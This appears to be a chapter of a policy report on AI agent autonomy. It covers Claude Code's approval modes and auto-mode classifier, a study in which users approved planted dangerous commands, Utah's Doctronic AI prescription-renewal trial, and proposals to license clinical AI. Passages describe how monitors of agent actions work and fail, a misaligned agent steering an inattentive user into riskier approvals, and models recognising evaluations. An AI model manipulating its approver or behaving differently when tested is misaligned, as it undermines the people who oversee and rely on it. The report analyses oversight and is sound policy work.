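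In manual mode, the user sees each proposed command and can approve it once or choose "don't ask again" for commands of that kind. The second choice works like a small standing order. According to Anthropic, it becomes a rule for future sessions on the same project, whereas approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Users can also write their own rules to allow an action, require approval for it or forbid it. A rule that forbids an action always overrides one that allows it, even if the rule allowing it is more specific.

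Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that replaces most of the user's approvals with an automatic check. The agent can read files and edit the project without this check. For most other actions, a second model, the classifier, reviews the user's messages and the proposed action. It doesn't see the agent's own explanations, because they might persuade it to approve something dangerous. The classifier first runs a fast check that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower one that reconsiders the blocked actions.

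For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code on her own computer. If the agent tries to delete versions her colleagues share, the classifier should block it, because her request was vague and the deletion is permanent. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

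OpenAI makes more use of limits on where the agent can act. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder but has no network access, and it must ask before going further, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The user can have a separate agent review these requests instead. The reviewer rejects the most dangerous actions and allows other high-risk ones only if the user has shown clearly enough that they want them. If the review fails or times out, the action does not go ahead. OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate because it trains the main agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat approvals as obstacles.

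Auto mode moves the user from approver towards observer, although she can still interrupt, and moves many actions from something like A2 to something like A3. Neither scale has a grade for actions that a machine reviews first, even though these may be much safer than actions with no review.

### Who can change the settings

Users have most of the day-to-day control. In Claude Code, a user can switch modes mid-session with a couple of keys and set the default mode for future sessions.

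The deployer can narrow those choices. An administrator at a company that uses Claude Code can set rules that staff cannot override, choose the starting mode for everyone, and disable auto or bypass mode. Codex has similar controls, and OpenAI uses them on its own staff. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that employees must keep the agent inside its restricted area and that the agent needs approval to contact an unfamiliar website.

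The developer defines what each setting does and chooses the default. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, decides which models can use auto mode and can turn the mode off remotely. The classifier's default rules also block the agent from changing its own permissions.

Anthropic first offered auto mode in Claude Code as a preview that users had to switch on, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It then made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, unless someone had chosen otherwise, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced. Large companies had longer to review the change, but current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except at organisations with a special set-up for US health privacy law, where sessions still start in manual mode.

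Many users therefore gave the agent more autonomy without deciding to. They could switch back, and Anthropic published its reasons and test results, but people often keep default settings. Even if the new default is safer, that doesn't settle whether a developer should be able to make this decision alone.

Frequent updates would also make autonomy certificates harder to administer. Claude Code went from version 2.1.205 in July 2026 to at least 2.1.302 by late November. Most of those updates were probably minor, but one changed the starting mode, and a certifying body would have to find the updates that mattered.

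### How users grant autonomy

Users were giving Claude Code more freedom before the default changed. An Anthropic study published in February 2026, and reported by The Decoder, found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes these findings to a change in how people supervise. People who approve every step have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to watch for trouble and step in. The second approach is closer to how a medical director oversees paramedics who use standing orders.

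The increase in automatic approval doesn't by itself show that people learned to trust the agent. Manual approval was the default, so part of the increase may reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences, as Anthropic acknowledges in the text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Anthropic also released better models during this period, so experienced users may have been trusting a better agent.

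In one study, Anthropic concluded that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. The study is better evidence of what users allow than of what they should allow, because Anthropic benefits if people use its agents for longer tasks, and an agent that can finish a long task may still do damage along the way.

By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which requires no approvals. No examiner or supervisor had to confirm that the agent was ready to work with less oversight, and the person who gave permission was often tired of being asked for approval.

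### Why habitual approval is weak supervision

Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see. Anthropic earlier put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI says its automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it examines. A good reviewer should approve nearly all safe actions, so the important measure is how often it stops the rare dangerous one.

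Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study to test whether they would reject a dangerous command when asked to approve it. Participants knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, rejected it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

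People rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. They may have stopped paying attention, although people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

The classifier also caught all but six of the commands that the people stopped, along with 800 that they approved. For these testers, adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

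The experiment probably exaggerates how careless real users are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its own product. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

Approving an AI agent's requests one by one encourages people to stop reading them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who approves everything makes the right choice 999 times and saves a little time on each, and nothing warns her that she has stopped checking. An Ontario paramedic, by contrast, phones the base hospital doctor only when her directives require it or don't cover the case, so the doctor has a reason to expect a difficult decision.

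Users are much more critical when Claude Code shows them a plan, and reject 39% of plans. Many of these rejections may have nothing to do with safety, since a user may want the work done differently. Still, they suggest that people do read plans, perhaps because a plan describes the whole job in ordinary language and appears less often than a request to run a command.

Habitual approval also makes the autonomy scales misleading. If a doctor signs all of an agent's prescriptions without reading them, the clinic will record this as human-confirmed execution (A2). In practice the agent is prescribing by itself, but without the limits that Liu and Liu would require at A3. The same thing can happen between people. Colleagues asked some of Britain's first paramedic prescribers to sign prescriptions for patients the paramedics had never assessed. Feng and colleagues also worry that a misaligned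 agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could exploit an inattentive user by gradually getting her to approve riskier actions.

Automatic checks have weaknesses too. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

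Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable because users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model judged how serious the harm was.

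Pan and colleagues suggest requiring pauses only for high-risk decisions and asking doctors for specific reasons when they sign, since doctors soon start entering the same stock phrase if the form accepts it. They also suggest tracking how often doctors override the AI system. A deployer could go further by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its experiment, to check whether the people approving its agents' actions are still reading the requests.

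## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah allows Doctronic, a health technology company, to use an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for people with long-term conditions, and the state decides how much the system may do without a doctor. The trial runs in a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited arrangement in which a government relaxes specific rules for a named company under agreed conditions. Doctors approve every renewal at first. Under the plan, they will eventually check only a sample of prescriptions after the AI has renewed them.

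The state announced the trial on 6 January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

### What the state agreed not to enforce

Doctronic, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the contract in October 2025. Its terms are in the Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The contract lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

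The Division did not give the AI system a licence. It promised not to enforce three sets of rules, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreed procedures:

- **Unlicensed practice.** Utah reserves the authorising of renewals for licensed professionals, but the Division will not act against Doctronic for letting its system do it.
- **Telehealth duties.** The Division treats the agreed procedures as meeting several of the duties of an online doctor. It also excuses the system from keeping a medical record for each patient.
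- **Discipline of the named prescriber.** A human professional's name goes on the renewal. The Division will not discipline that person merely for being named, provided they had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

The last promise makes this arrangement different from ordinary delegation, because the authority comes from the state rather than from the named prescriber, who may have made no decision about the patient.

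Utah could waive only its own rules. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

Patients keep any right they have to sue Doctronic, and the company must cover claims against the state agencies. The contract does not require insurance, but Doctronic bought malpractice cover. Saag writes in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat* that this cover holds the AI system to the same standard of accountability as a doctor. But Doctronic told users in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A liability insurer normally pays only what its customer owes, so these terms could have made the policy nearly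 worthless to an injured patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026.

### How a renewal works

Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has no refills left. She proves her identity online and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle. The system compares the label with Surescripts, a record of what pharmacies have dispensed to her. It then asks her whether the drug is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the case looks routine, the system approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply, and the pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, the system passes her to a doctor licensed in Utah. Either she or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

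The system depends heavily on what the patient tells it. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but the system can't.

The contract lists 192 drugs, ranging from vitamins and ibuprofen to antidepressants, contraceptives and drugs that prevent blood clots. The system may not renew controlled drugs, start a new treatment or change an existing one, and the list leaves out injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. Officials say the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose users need regular blood tests. In the same May memo, officials proposed requiring recent test results for several other drugs already on the list.

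### The shortage argument

Doctronic argued in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. Renewals take up doctors' time, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. State officials cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take medicines as prescribed. Utah had already given nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others more power to prescribe, so the AI system continues a policy of shifting work away from doctors.

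The death toll overstates what faster renewals could achieve, because some people forget their tablets, dislike the side effects or can't afford the drug. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes unaffordable medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The case for faster renewals is stronger for the about 22% of adults in Utah who have no primary care provider, but they are also the patients least likely to have a doctor who would notice a bad renewal.

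Doctronic's initial evidence came from a different task. In 500 urgent care visits by video or phone, its system and a doctor reached the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Good results on sore throats and rashes give some reason to run a trial, but they are little evidence that the system can judge whether a patient should stay on a heart drug for another three months.

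### From prior to retrospective review

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases passed to doctors |

Legal Reader reports that a doctor reviews the first group of renewals for each type of medication, but the contract sets the threshold at 250 patients across the whole trial. With 192 drugs, that is an average of 1.3 patients per drug. In phase 1, doctors would see many renewals of common drugs such as lisinopril and perhaps none of the rarer ones.

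The contract requires doctors to review every case in phase 2, and sampling begins only in phase 3, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase 2. The director of the AI office can amend the procedures in writing, so the state could reduce the phase 2 checks. However, when officials wrote to the state's medical board in April, they were still describing clinician review soon after each prescription.

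The contract lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but doesn't set the score that would end a phase. State officials say Doctronic must show consistent safety before moving on, which leaves them to decide what counts as consistent safety. They can hold the system back if something looks wrong, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether they advanced it too soon.

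### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months, all from phase 1. The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal accepted it 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor accepted 97% of the recommendations.

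For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommends renewal and the first doctor accepts | 66 |
| First doctor wants more information, but the second accepts | 4 |
| Neither doctor accepts the renewal as it stands | 2 |
| System passes the case to a doctor, who agrees that it should | 19 |
| System passes the case to a doctor, who thinks it was overly cautious | 9 |

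The doctors judged the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases in the last two rows. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, state officials welcomed this caution in a new system and wrote that they "aren't rushing" to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals.

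The first figure, 91%, is a better measure of agreement than the 97% figure. A second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had not accepted, so the second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor approved, so a wrong approval would have stood.

Even 91% is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors agree with one another. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed among themselves. This comparison is sensible, but the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a fainting spell, both doctors could wrongly approve the renewal. The base hospital doctors who advise Ontario paramedics by phone have the same problem.

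The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They may have been honest, but their employer wanted the system to pass, and they too could start approving out of habit. The state has begun an independent review.

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The trial was still in phase 1, which suggests fewer than 250 patients, although the state could have extended the phase beyond that number. With 200 requests, the system would have recommended renewal in 144, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% figure would be about 85% to 95%.

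After about three months, officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and the doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but officials thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Officials did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because they had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

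### What 250 clean cases would show

Suppose doctors finish phase 1 without finding a serious error. If each renewal has a probability *p* of containing one, and errors occur independently, the chance of finding none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate consistent with this result is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*.

| Renewals with no serious error | Highest rate not ruled out | Serious errors per 10,000 renewals at that rate |
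|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower than these upper limits. But doctors would also be quite likely to find no serious errors in phase 1 if the system were not very safe. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, they would have a 78% chance of seeing none in 250 cases and a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000.

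The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit after 250 clean cases doubles to about 2.4%. The calculation further assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that the system stays the same. Doctronic plans regular updates and wants to add more drugs. If it tuned the system to approve more renewals, the phase 1 results would be weaker evidence about the new version. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, warns of such "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes after approval with less scrutiny than the original product received.

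Sampling in phase 3 would find rare errors slowly. If the system issued 10,000 renewals in a month and ten of them contained a serious error, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Pharmacists and patients might notice and report some of the errors first.

None of this shows that the system is worse than a busy doctor, who may also renew prescriptions after a quick look. According to the May memo, national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited. To compare the two, the state would need independent reviewers to judge renewals from both without knowing which were which.

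### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. Without one, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

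The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Division and the AI office replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They invited the board to review the data and future proposals, and reminded it that its role was advisory.

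Unlike Ontario's Law Society, the board could not decide the matter itself, because the legal power belongs to Utah's Division, which had already signed the contract. The state's answer about safety was reasonable for phase 1, when the AI system could not send a prescription without a doctor. But it did not address the board's objection to the later phases, in which patients would get the drug before any review by a doctor. Doctronic had also said in its proposal that the trial would give the medical board a chance to learn from experience, which makes the failure to consult the board beforehand harder to excuse.

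The critics won some changes. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, and in the May memo officials proposed removing flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats that had stayed on the list after several doctors and pharmacists vetted the drugs before launch. For patients on any of three anti-clotting drugs, officials also proposed extra questions about bleeding and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. The state later confirmed in slides that it had removed one drug, which probably explains why Fierce Healthcare counts 191 drugs.

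Officials did not require access to patients' full medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not a recent kidney test or a hospital doctor's advice to stop taking a drug. The memo recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and record the reason if they decline both. Officials noted that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But the officials conceded that a pharmacist meets the patient in person, and that missing information matters most in the long-term conditions Doctronic treats.

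In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. By August the AI office had set up a joint working group with the board. According to the State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, the group's tasks include reviewing the proposed scope of AI systems and the evidence on their competence, and making recommendations to the board.

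### More companies, and the phase reached

Utah had already made agreements with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, for help diagnosing dental conditions (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*). By April 2026 it had also made one with Legion Health. In October it approved three more health trials, covering prescription refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

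The acne trial goes further than Doctronic's, because the AI system may start a treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health runs the trial, with three stages of review by doctors, and charges from $4.99 a month. Acne is a fairly low-risk place to begin. But Doctronic's simpler trial was still in phase 1 two months before Utah approved first prescriptions, so the state could have had little or no evidence from AI renewals issued without a doctor's prior approval. British paramedics gained wider roles in much the same way, before the evidence for them had been gathered.

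The state has tried to strengthen its checks. It announced outside evaluators along with the October trials (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). It also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test AI tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). About 40 more proposals were waiting when officials asked the medical board to help judge them.

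Doctronic's trial was still running on 1 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The original 12 months had ended in October, so the state had presumably granted the extension. The last phase publicly reported was phase 1, in August.

On 24 November the AI office published a draft law for the legislature's 2027 session. It defines "meaningful review" as a licensed professional evaluating a particular result for a particular patient before the result reaches that patient. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or giving a clinician too many results to judge properly does not count. Doctors' review of Doctronic's renewals would meet that definition in phase 1 but not in phases 2 or 3. The draft would allow systems to act without such a review only under a sandbox agreement, and no agreement could waive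 liability for malpractice.

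## Proposals to license AI systems, and whether the licence fits

Utah's sandbox agreements are temporary exceptions to rules written for people. Several groups have proposed a more permanent system for licensing AI that does clinical work. Some would license the AI system, others would license the company that runs it, and the American Medical Association would authorise only particular functions.

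### Licensing the system

In November 2025 Eric Bressman and three colleagues argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that generative AI should need a licence much like a doctor's or nurse practitioner's. They think the existing rules for medical software no longer fit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such software as a device, an approach that works best when one manufacturer makes a tool for one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. A modern AI system can do many tasks. One company may build the model, another may train it further for medicine, and a third may supply add-ons, so it is unclear which company is responsible to the regulator.

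Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a summary of the scheme. An AI system would take examinations in each intended skill, then work under supervision at an accredited centre in a kind of "residency". Its licence would list the functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow, and could withdraw one or switch the system off if the system's results were poor. The system would take updated tests every year.

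This closely follows the four gates for American paramedics, but has no equivalent of the accredited school. The licensing body would judge the finished system, not how the developer trained it.

In *JAMA* in April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel backed licensing AI systems and set a pass mark. Bergman explained to Penn LDI how this would work at a rural clinic that had lost most or all of its doctors. The system would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and pass any relevant specialist examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians reviewed the cases. If it did well, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that clinic, renewable every year or two.

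Bergman argues that AI can help existing doctors see only so many more patients, while a system that handles routine cases alone adds capacity. But in his example, the licensed system is allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, not to prescribe without a clinician. A clinic with no doctors would still need someone to review the trial cases and, after that, someone to prescribe. Doctors elsewhere could do both online, although that would use some of the time the system was supposed to save.

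### Licensing the company

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Under the bill, a company would hold the licence. The bill sorts AI services by autonomy and by how urgent the patient's condition is. A service that only gives information would never need a licence, while one that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a person supervising each case always would.

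A new company would normally hold a provisional licence for two years. During that time the state could limit the number of patients, the places served and the conditions treated, and could require doctors to review a set number of cases. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its service performed at least as well as a reasonably careful human clinician.

The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If it missed the deadline, a company that swore it met the minimum requirements would automatically receive a provisional licence, lasting 90 days or until the state decided. The deadline protects applicants from a regulator that stalls, but an understaffed office could license a system nobody there had examined.

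The bill also makes it hard to narrow what AI services may do. A state official would run the scheme with an advisory board of four clinicians, four experts in fields such as technology or patient safety, and one member of the public. The official would need the agreement of six of the nine members to adopt a general rule or new safety benchmark that materially restricted the scope of practice, so any four members could block it. The official would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients, and would have to show that no milder rule would deal with it. A rule that widened the scope would need neither the vote nor the evidence.

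The Cicero Institute says it wants to stop doctors from using safety rules to protect their own trade. Ontario's experience with family law suggests the worry is reasonable. But collecting substantial evidence of harm from a new technology usually takes time, and patients would be using the service in the meantime, though the official could still suspend or restrict an individual company.

Another clause weakens the limits on patient numbers and places. Patients in areas with too few health professionals could use the service despite those limits if they gave informed consent and had a doctor's referral. Doctronic says nearly all of Utah's counties include such areas, so the exception could cover much of the state.

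The bill has not become law anywhere. Versions introduced in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 did not pass, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The Iowa Legislature's text defined the licence holder as "a corporate or legal entity". A member of ALEC, an American association of state legislators, submitted nearly the same bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a draft for debate.

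### Authorising one function

The American Medical Association (AMA) published its own framework on 13 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that it consists of four questions about which tasks an AI agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable. The framework uses the word "licensure", but Nonalgorithmic points out that a footnote defines this as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity" and states that it is not a licence to practise medicine.

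Some AMA members wanted to go further, and in March they proposed a resolution calling for a model law to stop the national federation of medical boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers" (AMA, 2026). In November the AMA announced a new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

The AMA's distinction has a practical use, although doctors also have an obvious interest in keeping AI out of their profession. A system's authority to adjust blood pressure tablets would not extend to treating diabetes. Bressman's licence would also list permitted functions, so the two schemes are more alike than the argument over the word "licence" suggests. The Cicero bill differs more from both, because it would make the company a health care provider with its own patients.

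### How two legal regulators handled it

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI as a law firm. Garfield uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The regulator did not need a new kind of licence, because it already authorised firms as well as individual solicitors and could treat the AI system as part of how one firm works. Garfield must carry insurance, and the system needs the client's approval before each step. The system is not allowed to suggest case law, because language models sometimes invent cases.

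Garfield's work overlaps with an Ontario paralegal's, since both are allowed to help with small claims. But an Ontario paralegal holds her own licence, while Garfield's system works under the authority of a firm that includes solicitors.

In 2021, Ontario's Law Society opened Access to Innovation, a five-year pilot of a regulatory sandbox for legal technology. Companies, including those that are not law firms, can apply to offer a particular tool to the public. If the Law Society approves, it signs an agreement with the company that sets conditions and requires reports on how the tool performs. Like Utah's agreements, the agreement does not make the software a member of the profession.

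### When the licence holder changes

A paramedic's licence belongs to the person who passed the examination, so the state knows whose licence to suspend after a serious mistake. An AI developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so the version that treats a patient in June may not be the one that passed the examination in January.

Ontario paramedics have to prove every year that they are still in practice because people's skills change, though they usually fade gradually. A software update can improve one of an AI system's skills and damage another overnight, and the yearly retest in Bressman's scheme could come months later. The developer would have to repeat the tests whenever it made a significant change.

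The Cicero bill would require companies to keep an unalterable copy of every version of the software they use, including the model's weights (its internal numbers) and its instructions. An investigator could then rerun a disputed case on the version that handled it. This would make software easier to investigate in one respect than a doctor, who may not remember the patient and whose original decision can't be rerun.

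However, the bill exempts parts that the company cannot access, and gives another developer's general-purpose language model as an example. A company that built its service on such a model would save its own instructions but not the model that did most of the reasoning. The company would also have to keep the copies for only two years, so in a state where patients have three years to sue, it could delete the evidence before the case began.

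### The same mistake in every copy

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and the copies will tend to make the same mistakes. These shared mistakes can make the harm much less predictable, even when the average error rate is no worse than doctors'.

Suppose 100,000 patients see many different doctors, who each make a serious mistake in one case in 1,000, independently of one another. About 100 patients will suffer a serious mistake, and the total will almost always be between 70 and 130. Now suppose one AI system treats all 100,000. There is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that causes a serious mistake for 1% of patients, and otherwise it makes none. The expected number of patients affected is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or about 1,000.

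Copies of an AI system are also a poor source of second opinions. In Utah, a second doctor looked at renewals that the first had questioned. A second copy of an AI system would probably repeat the first copy's reasoning, including any errors.

The reply is that a shared mistake can be easier to find and correct. If a flaw affects 1% of patients, a trial of 300 typical patients has a 95% chance of including at least one affected patient, and careful reviewers should notice the flaw. The developer can then correct every copy of the system, while a medical board has no quick way to retrain 1,000 doctors. Human clinicians share mistakes too. Doctors taught paramedics in more than one country the mistaken diagnosis of excited delirium, which took years to remove.

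This reply works less well for rare flaws, which a small trial like the first phase in Utah will probably miss. A flaw that affects one patient in 10,000 would harm about 100 people in a million. A regulator can reduce the danger by raising the number of patients in stages as evidence accumulates. The Cicero bill allows such limits, but its exception for areas with a shortage of health professionals would weaken them.

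### What an examination can show

A medical licensing exam tests only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but it is useful because people who can answer difficult questions about heart disease have usually also learned to read a drug chart and to notice when a patient's story doesn't make sense. AI systems have more uneven abilities, so a model might explain a rare disease correctly and then miss that the record gives two different weights for the same child.

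Bergman's pass mark would probably exclude few leading models. Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that GPT-4, a much older model, beat the pass mark on practice questions for the US licensing examination by more than 20 percentage points. Licensing would therefore depend mainly on the supervised period to separate good systems from bad ones.

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study based on interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users of AI agents in health care, also found that evaluations favoured technical benchmarks over safety in real workplaces. Twenty interviews cannot show how often good test scores fail to carry over to practice. But Bergman himself cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a case in which they failed to. He concludes that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in another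 hospital's patients.

An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers have found that leading models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves at other times, though this doesn't show that a model would treat patients worse when it thought nobody was checking.

People also behave better under observation, and paramedics know when an examiner is present. Licensing bodies deal with this partly by reviewing ordinary work afterwards. The same method suits AI, because a system cannot tell which cases will be checked if reviewers choose them at random after it has finished them. This review comes too late for the patients in those cases, so a regulator would need to begin by limiting the system to low-risk work or having its decisions reviewed before they take effect. Reviewers would also have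 to look beyond the system's own account of each case, since that account may omit an important fact.

### What a system has to lose

A doctor who loses her licence loses her income and standing, which gives her a reason to be careful beyond her concern for the patient. An AI system has no livelihood to lose, a problem Nonalgorithmic raises with the Cicero bill. A medical board can ask a doctor to explain a choice, but under the bill the company would hold the licence while software made the decision.

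Suspending a practitioner's licence also protects patients directly by stopping the practitioner from treating them, whether or not the practitioner feared suspension. Bressman and colleagues would let a licensing board suspend an AI system, put it on probation or order its developer to correct it, and would list any such action in a public database.

Fear of punishment can still influence the people and companies behind an AI system. How much depends on who is held responsible for its mistakes, and the licensing schemes differ a good deal on this.

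| Scheme | Who answers for the AI system's mistakes |
|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | The supervising clinician and the institution for restricted licences and riskier functions, and the developer when the system has more autonomy |
| Cicero Institute | The licensed company, with a cap on some damages during the provisional period |
| AMA | The developer, the health system and the doctor, each according to what they knew and could have prevented |
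| Garfield AI's authorisation | The firm and its named solicitors |

Under Bressman's rule, a developer that wants more autonomy for its system has to accept more of the legal risk, which is a useful side effect. But the rule also gives a developer with an unreliable system a reason to keep a clinician in charge. The clinician would then be liable for errors that she might well miss after approving hundreds of similar requests. The AMA's approach seems fairer to her because her liability would depend on whether she had the information and time to prevent the mistake, although courts would need to decide that case by case.

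The Cicero bill would protect the company's medical director from automatic liability for the AI system's decisions. It would also cap damages for harms such as pain and suffering, except in cases of gross negligence. Companies would need malpractice insurance, with suggested cover of $1 million for each incident and $3 million in total. That may be enough for one doctor, but if a flaw in the AI system harmed 1,000 patients, $3 million would come to $3,000 each. Companies would have to take the number of patients into account, so a large service might have to buy much more cover.

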